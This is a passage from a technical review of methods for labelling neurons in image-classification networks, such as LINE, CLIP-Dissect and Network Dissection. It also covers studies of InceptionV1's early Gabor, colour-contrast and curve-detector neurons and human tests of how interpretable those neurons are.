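ImageNet's class names are a poor starting point for describing an early neuron because they name objects rather than colours or edges. LINE can produce a word like "stripes" only if the language model infers what the best-scoring objects have in common.

LINE's instructions encourage the language model to name a visual feature that the top concepts share. In one worked example, the answer for "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" is "polka dots". In another, a door, a screen, a book and some windows lead to "rectangle". The instructions for the summary use "grass", "crocodile" and "bushes" to arrive at "green texture". However, the three-word limit excludes phrases like "green-to-purple edge at 30 degrees", which a language model could easily write.

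A feature name must also score higher than the object names. "Polka dots" replaces "dalmatian" only if SDXL's pictures of polka dots activate the neuron more than its pictures of dalmatians do. LINE does not raise a name's score for being more general or closer to what the neuron computes.

For several late neurons, labels that named a feature scored lower than labels that named objects. For one neuron in ResNet50, the two best labels were "peacock" (3.32) and "bottlecap" (3.03). The language model summarised these as "iridescence", a sensible guess since peacocks and bottle caps share little except a colourful shine, but that label scored only 0.88. For another neuron, "french horn" scored 2.66, "safety pin" 2.57 and a summary about curved shapes 0.28.

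These scores could mean that the neuron does not respond to iridescence as such, in which case LINE was right to reject the word. They could also mean that the neuron responds to a kind of iridescence that SDXL's pictures don't show. Testing the neuron on real photographs of soap bubbles and oil films would help decide between these explanations, because the photographs show iridescence without peacocks or bottle caps.

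LINE can also label a neuron with an object when the neuron seems to detect the object's colours. Zaigrajew and colleagues examined neurons that matter for recognising particular classes in another ResNet50. One of the neurons for "daisy" was labelled "sulphur-crested cockatoo", a white parrot with a yellow crest. Daisies are usually white and yellow too, so the neuron may detect that combination. If so, this is a correlated-object error like "zebra" for stripes, but a single label is weak evidence.

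In the layers just before the output, only about a quarter of LINE's labels on average were new concepts, and the rest came from the ImageNet class names. That makes sense because many late neurons respond to objects. In an early layer, a high share of class names would suggest that the labels may describe the neurons poorly.

### A single pass through cropped images

Describe-and-Dissect, the free-form captioning method by Bai and colleagues, also uses a language model and generated pictures, but it uses the pictures only at the end, to choose among a few candidate labels. It adds crops of the probing images to the originals, so that a small region can be treated as a separate image.

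Like SAND's masks, the crops should help with early neurons because a patch of a zebra's coat shows the stripes without the rest of the animal. But Describe-and-Dissect makes only one pass, so if none of the candidates fits, it can't use the neuron's responses to find a better one. LINE can keep revising its guesses, but it doesn't take the photographs themselves as input.

### Scores in the late layers

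Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods on 100 neurons per network. The table shows the four convolutional networks, all tested at the average-pooling layer.

| | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC with generated pictures** | | | | |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
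| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| **Correlation on real photographs** | | | | |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

LINE has the highest AUC in every row. Its lead is partly due to the set-up. To make the comparison fair, Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the class names that CoSy had added to the vocabularies of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, but LINE itself starts from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. In the CoSy experiments, where the other two methods could use those names, both had an AUC of 0.93 on the ImageNet ResNet18, closer to LINE's 0.97. The two studies used different samples of neurons, so this is only a rough comparison.

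### Scores in the early layers

Zaigrajew and colleagues put the results for lower layers in an appendix because they consider the high-level concepts in deep layers more important for safety audits. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave out early layers altogether and concentrate on the second-to-last layer. They argue that features such as colour and texture are indispensable to a network but do little to help people understand it.

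The appendix covers five networks, with up to 100 neurons in each layer from layer1 to the last layer before the output. LINE had the highest average AUC and was the only method to stay above 0.8 in every layer. Describe-and-Dissect did consistently worse, even though it uses image crops. Zaigrajew and colleagues concede that LINE's starting list of concepts may sometimes make it do worse than methods with a vocabulary of low-level concepts, but they conclude that repeated refinement makes up for the poor start.

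An experiment on the late layers gives that conclusion some support. When Zaigrajew and colleagues started LINE from a random tenth of the class names, its AUC fell by at most 0.06, and in one case 58% of the final labels were new concepts. The MAD fell much further, from 5.63 to 3.74 for the ImageNet ResNet50. But a tenth of the list is still 100 object names, and late neurons often respond to objects. Describing an early neuron requires a different kind of word, which even a longer list of objects would not supply.

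An average of 0.8 also doesn't show what kind of labels LINE chose. In the idealised calculation for CoSy, a correct description scores 0.8 if 40% of the control photographs contain the feature, but a wrong label like "snorkeling" can score 0.8 too.

Describe-and-Dissect's poor results probably have little to do with early layers in particular, since its AUC is also below CLIP-Dissect's in all four late-layer rows above. Ji and colleagues also found that it scored lower on their own test, the activation rate, which measures how reliably pictures generated from a label activate the neuron. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the rate was 51% for Describe-and-Dissect and 55 to 58% for CLIP-Dissect, depending on the vocabulary. Human raters had given Describe-and-Dissect high marks for the same type of network, so its labels seem to suit people better than image generators. Its longer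 descriptions may be harder to turn into pictures, but neither study tested that.

### The search maximises nearly what the test measures

LINE's high scores are less surprising given how it chooses labels. It ranks them by the neuron's mean response to pictures of each label. The MAD formula also uses the average and standard deviation of the control responses, but these are fixed for any one neuron, so ranking by MAD gives the same order if the pictures are the same.

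The actual test uses new pictures and a different prompt, so a label chosen only because its five pictures happened to activate the neuron strongly should do worse there. But a label whose SDXL pictures reliably activate the neuron for the wrong reason will do well both times. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose their labels from responses to real photographs, so they don't have this advantage.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran the search with FLUX.1, a newer image generator, while the test still used SDXL. In another variant, LINE chose only from its starting vocabulary. These are the averages over all six networks, including two vision transformers:

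| | AUC | MAD | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE, searching with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, searching with FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Starting vocabulary only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

Changing the generator lowers LINE's AUC by only 0.02, so most of its lead can't come from quirks of SDXL. This is good evidence that the labels carry over between generators, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because both generators will draw stripes when prompted for a zebra.

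The second variant, which only chooses among existing names with the help of generated pictures, raises the AUC from 0.84 to 0.90, about half of the total gain. New proposals account for the rest, but they make almost no difference on real photographs.

### A check against real photographs

The correlations come from a version of the SigLIP simulation that Oikarinen and Weng brought to vision networks from research on language models. The simulation doesn't use an image generator, so the way SDXL draws a label can't raise its correlation.

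The paper prints correlations multiplied by ten, so LINE's figure of 0.57 for the ImageNet ResNet18 is a correlation of 0.057. Another entry is 1.11, which would be impossible for an unscaled correlation. All the values here are on the normal scale, and they are tiny. A correlation of 0.057 means that the label accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the neuron's responses.

They are also much lower than in earlier work. Oikarinen and Weng measured 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels in layer4 of an ImageNet ResNet-50, while Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.033 for the pooled version of the same kind of layer. The earlier test used SigLIP's estimated probabilities and the later one used its similarity scores, which may explain part of the difference. Comparing methods within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across the two.

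Even within the study, correlation and AUC rank the methods differently. Describe-and-Dissect has a higher correlation than LINE on both Places365 networks. Its average correlation over the four convolutional networks is also very slightly higher, at 0.058 against 0.056, although its average AUC is 0.83 and LINE's is 0.95. LINE has the best correlation overall only because of the two vision transformers, where a bug in the code for cropping images affected Describe-and-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect has a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect on all four convolutional networks, but only about half its correlation on average.

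Zaigrajew and colleagues confirm that, across neurons, LINE's scores on generated pictures are only weakly related to its correlations. Neither measure is definitive, and SigLIP has its own weaknesses with low-level features. But if AUC mostly measured label accuracy, the two measures should agree more closely.

The correlations cover only late layers, so they don't check LINE's success in layer1. Such a check matters more in layer1 because pictures of many different objects contain plenty of blue or plenty of diagonal edges.

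When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined each neuron's three best concepts with "and", the average correlation on real photographs rose from 0.047 to 0.072, while the AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. They did not make this the standard output because the combined labels can be too complicated or full of synonyms. A list could still be useful for an early neuron, because a reader who sees "zebra, crosswalk and barcode" will probably think of stripes, even if LINE never tried that word.

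### Can the image generator still explain the gap?

LINE's results show that SDXL can produce pictures that activate most layer1 neurons well when the prompts are better chosen. LINE scores high with the same generator and the same kind of test as other methods, so their low scores in early layers can't all come from pictures that lack low-level features.

A narrower version of the explanation is still possible. SDXL may draw stripes well when asked for a zebra but badly when asked for stripes. CoSy would then give the correct label, "stripes", a low score, as Kopf and colleagues feared for "white objects". In LINE, the same weakness would instead produce a wrong label with a high score. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that the search may rank a concept too low if the generator fails to draw it faithfully, in which case LINE would drop "stripes" and keep "zebra".

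The wording of the prompt can matter a lot, even for an ordinary object. LINE labelled one late neuron in the Places365 ResNet18 "swim suit". The swimsuit pictures that LINE generated produced a mean response of 5.52, about twice the level that only 1% of photographs exceed. In the CoSy test, which used the same generator with a different prompt, the label had an AUC of 0.42, below chance. The test pictures must have lacked something that the search pictures contained, possibly a person or a pool. Low-level features may be even more sensitive to the prompt. LINE's prompts specify "cinematic lighting" for some pictures and "natural sunlight" for others, which makes little difference to how recognizable a mug is but could change how much blue or contrast a picture contains.

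Some low-level descriptions work. Ji and colleagues tested two labels for a neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, both derived from the images that activated it most. Pictures generated from "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for "small round beards". A curly coat is a texture, and the generator drew it well enough to activate the neuron almost every time. But the texture belongs to an animal, and photo captions probably mention it fairly often. The image model in the monkey study mentioned earlier could not draw an edge at a chosen angle. Plain colours and patterns without an object are probably harder to draw than a curly coat but easier than such an edge.

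Using a better generator would also test the explanation. If the generator is the main problem, a newer one should raise scores more in early layers than in late ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared three generators on 100 neurons in the average-pooling layer of ResNet50. SDXL's pictures produced significantly stronger responses than those of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, but SDXL and FLUX.1 did not differ significantly. SDXL already does well on late neurons, so the comparison would be more informative in layer1.

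The choice of generator also affects the labels. In a smaller test with 30 neurons, switching generators changed the winning label for 80% of them, usually to a related one, such as "bookshop" instead of "bookcase". Several labels seem to score about equally well for the same neuron. This is harmless if they all name similar objects. But for a neuron that responds to blue, the top labels could be "blue", "ocean" and "snorkeling", and small differences in the pictures would determine which one LINE reports.

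Researchers could use LINE's records to settle much of this. The scoreboard stores every concept the search tried for a neuron, along with its score and pictures. Researchers could select the layer1 neurons for which the search tried both a feature and an object that shows it, such as "stripes" and "zebra", and use a simple program to measure how much of the feature the pictures contain. If the "stripes" pictures scored lower and contained fewer stripes than the "zebra" pictures, the generator would be the cause. If they contained just as many stripes and still scored lower, the neuron would probably respond to something more specific than stripes.

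Editing real photographs avoids the problem of generating a feature from scratch. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that strongly activated late neurons. Removing a carousel or a necklace often reduced the response to almost zero. The editor sometimes left the object in place, altered other parts of the picture, or changed the resolution. A change in resolution can lower a neuron's response on its own, which would be a serious problem in early layers, where neurons respond to fine detail. Testing the effect of colour doesn't require a generative model. A few lines of code can turn every blue pixel grey and leave the rest unchanged, which would show whether a neuron labelled "snorkeling" responds to the snorkel or only to the blue.

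## Formulas and words for the early layers of InceptionV1

The descriptions of early neurons discussed so far came from programs or crowd workers who spent about half a minute on each neuron. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI spent much longer on the early layers of one network, InceptionV1, which Google built in 2014. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families, then studied ten of them for months. If English lacks words for low-level features, even these researchers should have had trouble describing what they found.

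### Families of neurons in the first layers

The first layer, conv2d0, has 64 neurons with 7 by 7 filters, like conv1 of ResNet18. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) count 28 of these neurons (44%) as Gabor filters, which respond to edges or fine stripes at a particular angle. Another large family, the colour-contrast neurons, respond where one colour meets another, such as orange next to blue. A newsletter summary of the team's work, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, puts the two families together at 85% of the layer. By these figures, about 41% of the neurons are colour-contrast neurons and about 15% are in neither family.

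The number of families grows quickly with depth. The second layer, conv2d1, has seven, plus an uncategorised group. One of the new families, complex Gabor filters, responds to edges at a particular angle, regardless of which side is darker. The fifth layer, mixed3b, has more than a dozen families, including detectors for curves, fur and small heads. It also has many neurons that respond to something more specific than a texture but less specific than an object, and these are difficult to describe.

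People chose these families by eye, so the families could be somewhat arbitrary. To check the first two layers, Dey and colleagues recorded each layer's activations at one random position in each of a million photographs. They then used independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources, to find 16 main directions of variation. A program drew pictures for points along each direction. In both layers, the pictures showed all seven properties that the researchers expected from the hand-made families: the angle, frequency and phase of edges, and four colour contrasts (green and purple, orange and blue, green and red, blue and red). But the researchers interpreted the pictures themselves and knew what they were looking for, which they acknowledge could have biased them.

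In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) used a program to group the features in mixed3b by comparing the layer's responses to rotated and mirrored versions of the same images. The groups matched feature types that earlier researchers had proposed.

### The Gabor function

A short formula gives the approximate weights of a Gabor filter. This is the version in *GaborNet* (2019), without its imaginary part:

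g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here x and y are a pixel's distances from the centre of the filter. The cosine produces parallel light and dark stripes, and the exponential makes them fade with distance from the centre. Four numbers determine the result:

- θ is the orientation. It gives the direction across the stripes, so the stripes are vertical when θ is 0.
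- ω is the frequency, or how quickly light and dark alternate. If ω is 90 degrees per pixel, the pattern repeats every four pixels.
- ψ is the phase, which shifts the stripes sideways within the filter.
- σ is the width of the patch in which the stripes are visible.

Some versions of the formula differ. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2019), a larger σ makes the patch narrower, and a fifth number sets how elongated the patch is.

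The phase is the hardest of the four to picture. These are the weights along the middle row of a 7 by 7 filter with vertical stripes, a σ of 1.5 pixels and a pattern that repeats every four pixels:

| Pixels from centre | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0° | 0 | −0.41 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.41 | 0 |
| ψ = 90° | −0.14 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.14 |
| ψ = 180° | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

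With a phase of 0°, the filter responds most to a light line between two dark ones. At 90° it responds to an edge with light on the left, and at 180° to a dark line between two light ones. At 270° the edge would have light on the right.

The formula fits some trained filters closely. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports an average correlation of 0.926 between 48 first-layer filters and their Gabor approximations, so the formula accounted for roughly 86% of the variation in the filters' weights. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the 48 best-fitting filters and had added a layer that sharpened the filters' tuning for orientation. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of most networks. But an approximation may be enough, since several networks kept high accuracy after Pérez and colleagues replaced up to three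 early layers with Gabor filters.

The formula therefore works for many early neurons, as the missing-words explanation predicts. That explanation also predicts that phrases will fail, but each number in the formula can be put into fairly simple words. "Fine vertical stripes" covers the orientation and frequency, and "light on the left" covers the phase. Complex Gabor filters are even easier to describe because their phase doesn't matter.

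### Testing curve detectors with drawn curves

The ten neurons that the team studied most closely are in mixed3b, and each responds to curves facing a different direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the radius of these curves as about 60 pixels.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of them, neuron 379, show clocks. A program that labelled the neuron from its top-activating images could easily choose "clock", which would be a correlated-object error. Something similar seems to have happened with another mixed3b neuron, which Network Dissection matched best with cats although it appears to detect whiskers that point left.

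To test whether the neurons respond to curves themselves or to curved objects such as clocks, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) used plain computer-drawn curves whose direction and radius varied independently. The best curves activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges, which can be treated as curves with an infinite radius.

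The neurons seem to detect curvature rather than respond to any shape that faces the right way. The researchers tested this with drawn corners, which they rounded off step by step. The neurons responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder.

They also checked the description against photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated pictures, without knowing how strongly each one had activated neuron 379. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total estimated activation. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and labelling mistakes, since many "unrelated" pictures contained faint curves. Cammarata had trouble spotting these because hours of looking at curves had produced afterimages. Relying on a single labeller who helped develop the hypothesis is not ideal, but the results from the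 drawn curves also support the description.

Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a small circuit by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works, and its responses closely resembled those of the real neurons. This is the strongest evidence that they understood these neurons. Few descriptions of late neurons have passed a similar test.

However, even the best description is incomplete. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change a neuron's response by several standard deviations, which neither "a curve with a radius of 60 pixels that opens upwards" nor a simple formula would predict.

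A simple drawing program can clearly produce strong responses in early neurons, such as the one of 24 standard deviations. In CoSy, which uses generated pictures, the correct class names for ResNet18's output-layer neurons had an average MAD of only 6.46. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 24 is a maximum for one position in the network's map, while MAD is based on averages. If "curve" scored badly in CoSy, the first things to check would be the pictures and the averaging.

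### Detectors that single neurons had missed

The ten curve detectors don't cover the full circle evenly, and there are two large gaps between the directions they respond to. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a much larger set:

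x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here x is the list of neuron activations at one position in an image, and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons, so a feature can be spread over several neurons. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is how strongly pattern dᵢ is present, and at any given position it is zero for most patterns.

Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curve directions that no known neuron covered. The network had therefore represented those directions without a dedicated neuron for any of them.

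The autoencoder also split up neurons with more than one function. Neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different directions, separated mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a remaining double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank when Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which Olah's team could not place in any family, split into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters.

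There is a name for each part of neuron 44 but not for the whole neuron. If the other uncategorised neurons are similar, they are hard to describe because they do several things at once, even though English has words for each of those things. Gorton presents these cases as examples from an early report, so it isn't clear how common they are.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that even the autoencoder's features are too narrow. They trained a model whose basic unit is a block of several patterns instead of a single pattern, and one block stayed active for curves in every direction. When they rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. Three simple waves explained 89% of the variance in that activity: one repeating every 360 degrees (59%), one every 180 degrees (18%) and one every 120 degrees (12%).

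Their model was designed to find groups like this, so it would tend to merge related features. But if they are right, the ten neurons are slices of a single continuous quantity, the direction of a curve. That phrase describes the whole block well, but identifying a particular neuron within it takes a number.

### Angles in words and in degrees

English has few everyday words for angles. "Horizontal", "vertical" and the two diagonals divide the 180 degrees of possible line orientations into four bins of 45 degrees, so the nearest word can be off by up to 22.5 degrees.

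Whether that matters depends on how precisely a neuron is tuned. For the example filter in the table above, the response to stripes of the right width falls to about two thirds of its maximum when they are 22.5 degrees off, and to about a fifth when they are 45 degrees off. Stripes at the angle named by the right word would therefore always produce a fairly strong response, while stripes at the angle named by a neighboring word would often produce a weak one. Filters with a larger σ or finer stripes are tuned more precisely, so their response would fall further for the same error in angle.

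Curves need more words because a curve that opens upwards is different from one that opens downwards. Eight compass directions again divide the 360 degrees into bins of 45 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues found that neuron 379's response drops to around zero for photographs of curves about 45 degrees off its preferred direction. If the response fell linearly, a curve drawn in the nearest of the eight directions would be at most 22.5 degrees off and would still produce at least half of the maximum response.

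So for these neurons, the words are about as precise as the tuning, but they are less useful for telling neurons apart. Four angle words cover 28 Gabor filters, an average of seven each, and at least two of the ten curve detectors must share a label because there are only eight directions. However, most of the tests described so far don't measure whether a label distinguishes a neuron from its neighbours, so the lack of precise angle words shouldn't lower the scores much.

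The phase probably matters even less in these tests. A pale stripe has one edge with light on its left and another with light on its right, and most photographs contain both kinds of edge. A neuron's average response over a whole photograph should therefore be similar whichever kind it detects.

### What English can say and what people usually say

A specialist can write "an edge at 30 degrees, dark above light" and another specialist will know what to draw. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* uses the linguistic term "codability" for how easy something is to describe in a language, not whether it can be described at all. Low-level features seem to have low codability in English, but they can still be described.

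*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of early InceptionV1 neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the outline of an object in front of a blurred background. No everyday word exists for this, and Olah and colleagues say that the neurons confused them at first. Once they understood the neurons, a short phrase was enough to describe them, so the difficult part was working out what the neurons did.

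| Neuron | Phrase in plain English | Single word that might fit its top images |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor filter | "fine diagonal stripes" | "veined" |
| Colour-contrast neuron | "orange next to blue" | "blue" |
| Curve detector | "curve that opens upwards" | "clock" |
| High-low frequency detector | "fine detail beside a smooth area" | "blurry" |

The single words are illustrations, but "veined" has some basis. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind Network Dissection, lists labels for the 96 neurons in an AlexNet's conv1. Only 13 passed the IoU cutoff of 0.04. Of those, six are labelled with colour names, five "veined", one "frilly" and one "sky". *GaborNet* describes AlexNet's first-layer filters as mostly Gabor-like, so "veined" probably stands for edges or stripes at several angles.

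Network Dissection's texture words come from *Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2013). Cimpoi and colleagues started with 98 English texture words from a psychology study by Bhushan, Rao and Lohse. According to *From BoW to CNN* (2018), people in that study sorted the words into eleven main clusters by similarity. Cimpoi and colleagues dropped words that describe the shape of a surface, such as "corrugated", and words that needn't refer to anything visual, such as "messy". They also merged near-synonyms like "coiled" and "corkscrewed", which left 47 words.

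Those 47 words include "banded", "cobwebbed" and "zigzagged", but none describe angle, colour or scale. The list is reasonable for its purpose, which was to collect words that ordinary people use for whole surfaces, but it is poor for describing Gabor filters. Cimpoi and colleagues also call the words subjective, and collected five judgements of each label to get a reliable answer.

People can describe a texture in much more detail when asked to. In *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (Wu, Timm and Maji, 2020), crowd workers described 5,369 pictures from the same collection in at least five words each. The guidelines suggested mentioning features such as colour, shape and pattern. The descriptions averaged 7.1 words, compared with 4.5 for the human descriptions of neurons collected for MILAN. Some of the texture descriptions mention the colour of dots and stripes, which the 47 words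 can't express.

The workers used 22,435 different phrases, but about 70% of the phrases for an average picture came from the 655 frequent ones. People seem to share a core vocabulary for textures and differ mainly in the details they add. The agreement is probably somewhat inflated, because the workers also saw the picture's category, such as "dotted".

Wu and colleagues point out that the usual datasets of captioned pictures focus on objects, and their captions rarely describe texture. This may be the main limit on methods that use CLIP, because a phrase that every English speaker understands can still be rare in captions.

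They found problems in experiments with 1,100 recoloured patterns, in which they gave models a phrase such as "pink dots" and measured how well the models ranked matching pictures above others.

| Task | Models | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pink dots, or dots on a pink background? | 45–48% | 50% |
| Pink background, or pink dots? | 52–60% | 50% |
| Right colour and right pattern | 36–42% | 7% |
| Right pair of colours | 22–27% | 5% |

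The models had learned both the colours and the patterns, but they couldn't match each colour to its part of the picture, which a person does easily. A description of a neuron that responds to light on one side and dark on the other, or to orange inside and blue outside, has to convey which colour goes where. These models date from 2020 and are much weaker than current ones, so the figures are mainly useful as an example of how a method can fail even when the description is adequate.

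### Are colour neurons easy to name?

One objection to the missing-words explanation is that many early neurons respond to colours, and English has plenty of colour words. The 2017 ratings support this, since raters accepted human labels for AlexNet's conv1 colour neurons much more often than for its texture neurons.

Most English speakers also know more colour words than the methods allow. In *The color communication game*, one player named a colour and another had to identify it. English speakers used an average of 21 different terms in their first round and 26 once they had some experience, compared with the 11 in Network Dissection. Their vocabularies varied more than these averages suggest, since more than a third of all the terms were each used by fewer than four people.

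Some colours are much easier to name than others. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* cites earlier work in which speakers of English and two other languages found very greyish colours hard to name. A neuron that responds to blue, for example, could therefore look easier to describe than it is. Its top-activating images probably show the strongest blues, which everyone calls "blue", while the images that activate it moderately may show greyish shades that people would name differently or not at all.

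How easy something is to name also depends on the language. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues report in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (2016) that Hadza speakers in Tanzania left many colour samples unnamed and agreed little on most of the others. The Somali speakers in the communication game used about 10 terms each, half as many as the English speakers. If missing words caused the gap between early and late layers, colour neurons should be harder to label in these languages than in English, but nobody seems to have tested this.

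Most of the colour-sensitive neurons in InceptionV1's first layer respond to a contrast between two colours instead of a single one. The word "blue" only partly describes a neuron that detects orange next to blue, and a plain blue picture might not activate it. Colour neurons are still easy to describe in English with a short phrase like "orange next to blue", but a method that can output only one word will often get them wrong.

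### Adding the missing phrases

The strong form of the missing-words explanation, that English can't express what early neurons detect, is false for most first-layer neurons in InceptionV1 and for its curve detectors. The weak form, that English has no single common word for many of these features, is clearly true. It can explain bad labels from methods with one-word vocabularies, but it's less convincing for methods that can write phrases, such as MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect.

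About 15% of first-layer neurons have no clear function and belong to no family, and the researchers had neither a phrase nor a simple formula for them.

Researchers could test the weak form directly by adding 95 phrases to CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 words, which would take a few minutes, and running it on InceptionV1. Four angles, two levels of fineness and four phases combine into 32 phrases for Gabor filters, such as "fine vertical edges with light on the left". Network Dissection's 11 colours make another 55 pairs, and eight directions are enough for curves. InceptionV1 suits the test because its hand-made families give approximately correct labels for early neurons. If CLIP-Dissect chose the right phrases, the original word list was at fault. If it still chose "clock" for a curve detector, the fault would lie in how it matches words to pictures, which the results with pink dots suggest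 is a real possibility.

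## Predicting neurons from pictures without words

A poor label for an early neuron could mean that the neuron has no simple function, or that its function is hard to put into words. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by testing people with pictures alone. If people look at pictures that strongly activate a neuron and can then predict which new pictures will do the same, the neuron follows a pattern that people can see, even if its label is poor.

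### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on InceptionV1, the network whose early layers Olah's team studied, and reported it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant in the standard version saw nine reference images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the neuron strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

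The reference images were either natural photographs or synthetic feature visualisations. The strongly activating photographs all came from the 110, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most, which made the task as easy as possible.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and used 45 neurons, five from each of nine layers (mixed3a to mixed5b). In each layer, the researchers picked four neurons at random and a fifth because it looked easy to interpret. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without such experience, and used 80 random neurons from five of the nine layers.

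| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Participants scored close to chance without reference images, so the pictures helped them predict the neurons' behaviour. People without experience did about as well as experts, and the hand-picked neurons were hardly easier than the random ones. This suggests that most of these neurons are understandable, at least at the extremes of their behaviour.

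### Accuracy by layer

Accuracy was high in most layers and showed no clear trend with depth. Only the first and last of the nine layers, mixed3a and mixed5b, seemed slightly harder. But each layer had only 50 answers per type of reference image, so an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. The experiment could have missed a small difference between early and late layers.

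One mixed3a neuron seems to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Eight of the ten participants chose correctly after seeing natural photographs, and seven did after seeing synthetic images, in which the stripes were surprisingly unclear. Synthetic images didn't work better in lower layers than in higher ones, although Borowski and colleagues had expected them to. The neuron hardest to predict from natural photographs was in mixed5b, and only four participants chose correctly for it.

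The experiment left out the output layer and the three layers before mixed3a, so it provides no evidence about neurons like those in conv1 of ResNet18.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with 767 neurons from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. For each network, they picked layers at random and then neurons within them, so that wide late layers would not dominate the sample. About 30 people judged each neuron. Average accuracy with natural photographs was around 80%.

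In most of the networks, a layer's position did not predict accuracy well. In the two networks trained with CLIP, however, people predicted neurons in later layers much better than those in early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. They left out the first convolutional layers because researchers can inspect those filters directly.

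A program can take the place of the participants. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people, to compare the two new photographs with the reference images. The probability that the program chooses correctly is:

p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

q⁺ is the new photograph that activates the neuron strongly, and q⁻ is the one that activates it weakly. E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of reference images, and s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 if the expression in square brackets is zero. The researchers set the constant α using 5% of the neurons that people had judged in the 2023 study. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

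The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual neurons, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human answers allowed. The researchers then used the program to pick the untested neurons it predicted would be easiest and hardest in two networks, and answers from 236 new participants confirmed its predictions.

This allowed them to score more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Average scores start high, fall over the first fifth of a network's depth, rise steadily, and drop again in the last tenth. These averages differ by only a little over 0.1. The study again left out each network's first and last layers. InceptionV1's mixed3a is roughly a fifth of the way through the network, so the dip fits the slightly lower human accuracy there. The high early scores also resemble the ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels, which were best in conv1 and worst in the middle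 layers.

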